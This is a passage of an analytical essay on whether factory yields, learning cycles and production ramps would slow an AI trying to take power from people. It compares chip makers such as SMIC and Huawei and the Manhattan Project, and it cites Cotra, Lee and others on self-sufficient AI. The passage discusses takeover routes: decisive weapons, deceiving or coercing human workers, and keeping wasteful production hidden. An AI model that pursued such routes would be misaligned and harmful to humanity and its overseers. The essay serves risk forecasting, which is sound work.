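Suppose developing it took 200 learning cycles in sequence. That would take less than seven months if each cycle lasted a day, almost four years if each lasted a week, and about 67 years if each lasted four months, as in a leading chip process. The cycles might be short, because chemical reactions and very small machines can be fast, but they could take months if each change meant building a new instrument. A superintelligence could reduce the number of cycles, but nobody knows how many would be needed without one.

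Epoch AI wants researchers to make such estimates for one technology at a time. They would first define a concrete technology, such as a probe that can land in another star system and build copies of itself. They would then state their assumptions about AI, including the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machines they control, and estimate the time or resources those AIs would need. Epoch AI can think of only one public example, in which Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double it within weeks.

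One objection is that nobody can predict technologies this far ahead. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked predictions that succeeded. These examples are good evidence that people can sometimes work out what physics allows, but they are less helpful for predicting how long development will take, because engineers spent much of those 41 years building and testing rockets.

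Superintelligence is hard to model, so Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that are each as good as the top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, much smarter AIs could too. But if they would need 30 years of trials, a superintelligence might find a design that needs far fewer trials. A useful estimate would therefore list the trials that have to happen one after another, how long each would take, and why a better designer couldn't skip it.

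## Whether an AI seeking power needs efficient production

Forecasts of fast industrial growth assume that the owner of the factories wants as much output as possible. An AI trying to take power from people might want much less output, and might not care how much that output cost. Whether a slow ramp would hold the AI back depends on what it needs to make.

### Three aims and what each requires

The AI might want only a few decisive devices, such as a weapon that nobody could defend against. Yield and unit cost would then hardly matter. If 1% of units worked, getting ten good ones would take about 1,000 attempts, which a pilot line might manage. Devices that have to work only once don't need to last, and the AI could make up for poor reliability with spares. If each device had an even chance of working and failures were independent, 28 devices would give a 96% chance that at least ten worked.

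But a shared design flaw could make all 28 fail. The AI could skip raising the yield from 1% to 80%, but it would still need however many learning cycles it took to get the first device working. Epoch AI notes that measures such as GDP can be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive, so we can learn little about this danger from growth forecasts.

Keeping AI running without people is a much bigger job. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, imagines a population of AIs that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots to maintain them all. Money would no longer matter, but the machines would have to build their replacements before they wore out.

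Suppose a set of machines could build one copy of itself a year if every unit worked. With a yield of 50%, it builds half a copy a year. If machines last ten years, a tenth of them wear out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 40% a year. The table shows how the result depends on yield and on how long the machines last:

| Yield | Machines last ten years | Machines last five years |
|---|---|---|
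| 80% | Doubles in 1 year | Doubles in 1.2 years |
| 50% | Doubles in 1.7 years | Doubles in 2.3 years |
| 20% | Doubles in 7 years | Never grows |
| 10% | Never grows | Halves in 7 years |

A yield of 20% is therefore enough if the machines are durable, but too low if they last half as long. Real supply chains have a different yield at every stage, but there is a similar threshold below which they can't sustain themselves.

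The AI might also want to outgrow its rivals. The yield this requires depends on how fast they grow. Suppose the AI starts with an industry a hundredth the size of the human economy, which grows at 3% a year. If its machines last ten years and its yield is 80%, it catches up in about seven years. At a yield of 20% it needs about 66 years, which would give people plenty of time to respond. It would never catch up with another AI-run industry that had better yields.

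Ajeya Cotra thinks such dominance would come well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient. By the time it came, in Cotra's account, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### The case for tolerating waste

Commercial yield targets come from the need to make a profit. An owner that didn't need a profit could accept a lower yield and throw the bad units away. At a yield of 10%, it would need to start eight times as many wafers as at 80% to get the same number of good chips.

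A fall in yield from 80% to 10% makes each working die eight times as expensive, but it can add much less to the cost of the finished product. The Chinese company Huawei builds its Ascend 950 AI chip from two dies of about 4 cm² each, and Epoch AI assumes that the version with faster memory sells for about $20,000. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 140 dies. The two dies in each chip then cost about $180 at 80% yield and $1,430 at 10%. The difference is about 6% of the selling price, provided that engineers find the bad dies before attaching expensive memory to them.

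The best historical precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders did not know which way of making the bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. They built three kinds of plant to enrich uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. The project cost about $2 billion, most of which went on these plants and reactors and only about 4% on the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

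One of the uranium plants, Y-12 in Tennessee, was very wasteful. The useful kind of uranium makes up less than 1% of the natural metal, so even a perfect plant would have rejected most of what went in. But at first only about one part in 5,800 came out as product, and much of the rest splattered inside the equipment. Copper was scarce, so engineers borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. None of the three enrichment plants enriched uranium well enough by itself, so engineers passed it through one after another. The United States still had usable bombs within three years of the army taking charge. It shut down most of Y-12's separating machines soon after the war, once a cheaper method could replace them.

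The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that a few decisive devices can be built without efficient production. But it could draw on the rest of American industry, and it employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It also ran into surprises that money didn't prevent. Y-12's first magnets short-circuited and had to go back to the manufacturer, and in 1944 Los Alamos abandoned one bomb design because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from earlier laboratory samples. A generous budget let the project try several approaches at once, but people still had to wait for the results.

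### SMIC's chips for Huawei

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, is a more recent example. US export controls prevent it from buying EUV lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns with older machines and many more steps. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process. Its transistors were slightly denser than those of TSMC's N6, which has access to EUV, but achieving this density made SMIC's process more complex and less well controlled.

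Outsiders know SMIC's yields only from unnamed sources. In February 2025, Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* relayed a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's best AI chip had risen to nearly 40%, which made the production line profitable for the first time. Huawei was aiming for 60%. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, reportedly gets a yield of about 20% on its largest dies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that the company still planned to more than triple its output.

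China's memory industry, including the chipmaker CXMT, is taking the same approach. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that CXMT would begin producing an advanced type of memory within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. About 70% of SK hynix's chips work, so CXMT has to start roughly two to four times as many chips for each one that works.

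These companies still want to make money, and a protected market helps them do so. Chinese buyers have trouble getting Nvidia's best chips, so they will pay for worse ones. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion the following quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These totals cover everything SMIC makes, so they don't prove that its advanced chips are profitable, but they suggest that it can afford a lot of waste.

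Chip makers can also adapt the product to a poor process. Huawei's previous AI chip had two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, and Epoch AI thinks the company chose smaller ones for the Ascend 950 to improve yield. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 1.37 cm² has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the Poisson model gives yields of 18% for Huawei's older dies and 35% for the new ones, so the change would roughly double the working silicon from each wafer.

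Another response is to make more wafers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) describes China's effort to do this. Making five times as many wafers at a 20% yield would produce as many good chips as making the original number of wafers at a 100% yield.

Low yields have not stopped China from making useful AI chips. STEEL Team and colleagues argue that domestic chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's. But China is far from outgrowing its rival. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Low yield is only one reason for the gap. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, and the company is short of fast memory.

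Huawei's output also makes an inefficient industry look more capable than it would be alone, because other companies' efficient factories supplied some of the hardest parts to make. Many of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips reportedly came from TSMC, and a teardown also found Korean memory in them.

### What waste uses up

An AI that didn't care about money would still have a limited number of machines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the same production lines. Each wafer that yields mostly bad dies for one company takes up machine time that another could have used. If a factory with a yield of 80% needed ten EUV machines, the same output at a yield of 10% would need 80 machines, which is more than ASML expects to be able to make in 2026.

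Inefficient products also keep using extra resources after they leave the factory. STEEL Team and colleagues compared the main processor core in Huawei's phone chip with one of Apple's low-power cores. On one test, Apple's core did 20% more work while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so Huawei's core needed more than five times as much energy for the same work. Although part of the difference comes from the design rather than the manufacturing, an AI that relied on such chips would have to build more power plants.

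Losses also multiply when a product passes through several low-yield stages. If each of five stages ruins half the units, 3% survive, so the factory has to start 32 units for every good one. Without tests between stages, all 32 go through all five, which takes 160 operations, compared with five in a perfect process. If engineers can remove the bad units after each stage, the number falls to 62.

A factory wastes less work when it can make and test the parts separately. A product assembled from five parts, each with a yield of 50%, then needs about ten parts instead of 32 complete attempts at the product. In an example from Epoch AI, engineers stack two large dies that each have a yield of 12%. Only about 1% of the stacks would work, unless the engineers could test the dies before joining them.

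All of this depends on good tests, and tests have to be better when yield is low. Suppose a test passes every good unit and 5% of the bad ones. From 1,000 units with a yield of 80%, it passes 800 good units and ten bad ones. With a yield of 10%, it passes 100 good units and 45 bad ones, so almost a third of the accepted units are faulty. Latent defects would add to the faulty units. Someone who needs ten working devices can try each one or use spares, but this is harder for a power station or a chip factory, which contains thousands of parts that have to work together.

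Faulty parts are most harmful when they go into the machines that make more parts. *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, an older report by Shilov, notes that foreign suppliers had become reluctant to service equipment in China for fear of US sanctions, and that the machines broke down more often and produced more defective chips. An AI that made its own replacement parts badly could face a worse problem, because the bad parts would cause breakdowns and the breakdowns would delay better parts.

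Robots would face a similar threshold. If a robot breaks down after every seven days of work, and each repair takes another robot two days, repairs use 29% of all robot labour. If each repair takes seven days, the robots have no time for anything else.

Wasteful production is also harder to hide. Making eight times as many wafers takes far more machines, electricity and chemicals, and suppliers would notice the orders. Analysts already try to estimate how much memory is smuggled into China by looking for unusual jumps in two distributors' monthly revenue, though Epoch AI calls its own estimate highly speculative. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public despite its size, but wartime censorship helped, and Soviet spies infiltrated it anyway. A pilot line making a few devices would be much easier to overlook than a wasteful industry, even if it discarded nearly everything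 it made.

### Using people and their factories

An AI could avoid most of this waste by ordering ordinary parts from factories that already make them well. It would need its own trials only for whatever was new. In the first stage of industrial growth that Forethought describes, AI directs human workers. This stage requires no new robots, so it could come early. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones.

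Tacit knowledge would also be less of an obstacle, because experienced workers would still be doing the jobs they know. They might not realise they were working for an AI. But the AI would have to keep the arrangement going for as long as production lasted, and people could stop production by refusing to work, cutting off the power or seizing the goods.

Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs needed. Cotra therefore does not want developers to wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. This seems right, since governments and companies have often controlled workers whose skills they could not replace.

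Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could be dangerous. They could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. They could start from data centres that people had already built, without running a factory themselves.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a fictional story in which an AI works through people and their industries until its own machines can replace them. They do not think the outcome depends on this route, because a superintelligence would probably find technologies that nobody has thought of. They point out that living things are already tiny factories that copy themselves, but we can't infer from this how many trials an AI would need to design new ones. If it needed very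 few, production ramps in ordinary factories would provide little protection.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. On those routes, slow production ramps would give people more time. They would delay an AI much less if it needed only a few new devices or could rely on human workers.

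### Doing without people

As Cotra points out, an AI that wanted to kill everyone would first have to be self-sufficient, or killing them would destroy the industry that kept it running. It would not need good yields in every factory, but it would need every part of its supply chain to work. Even if it made excellent chips, production would eventually stop without replacement pumps.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his central guess is 50 years.

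Lee's main reason is that robots take a long time to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. A delivery robot that seemed ready for wide use six years earlier was still far from common. Lee grants that an AI needing only a thousand robot bodies could cope with frequent breakdowns by repairing or replacing them, but thinks it would need vastly more, spread across mines, forests and telephone poles around the world. Specialised machines might do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the rest.

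Lee also thinks that if everyone who worked in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI companies will already have trained their systems on the workers' know-how, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by reading and by trial and error. The training argument is stronger for chip factories than for obscure suppliers, where the savings might not justify the effort. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

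Time matters less if the AI inherits a large stock of equipment. Suppose it starts with ten million AI chips, and a tenth of those still working fail each year. Even if it made no new ones, about 35% would still work after ten years. To keep ten million running, it would need a million new chips a year, fewer than Huawei expects to make in 2026. Cotra adds that AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient.

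This makes low yield in the chip factory a fairly minor obstacle to self-sufficiency. Making the lithography machines, pure chemicals and power equipment would be harder. Huawei's suppliers can still buy much of their equipment abroad, but an AI without people would have to make all of it.

Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities. That looks optimistic if many of the factories still had to be built, since an advanced chip factory alone can take two to four years. It is more plausible if companies have already automated most of the work for profit, as Cotra expects, because the AI would then inherit factories that had finished their ramps.

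Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how many people it still needs, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions today. Lee thinks even a society run by AI, with people following instructions through earpieces, would need about that many. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to find enough willing or coerced helpers that it wouldn't have to automate the last and most awkward jobs.
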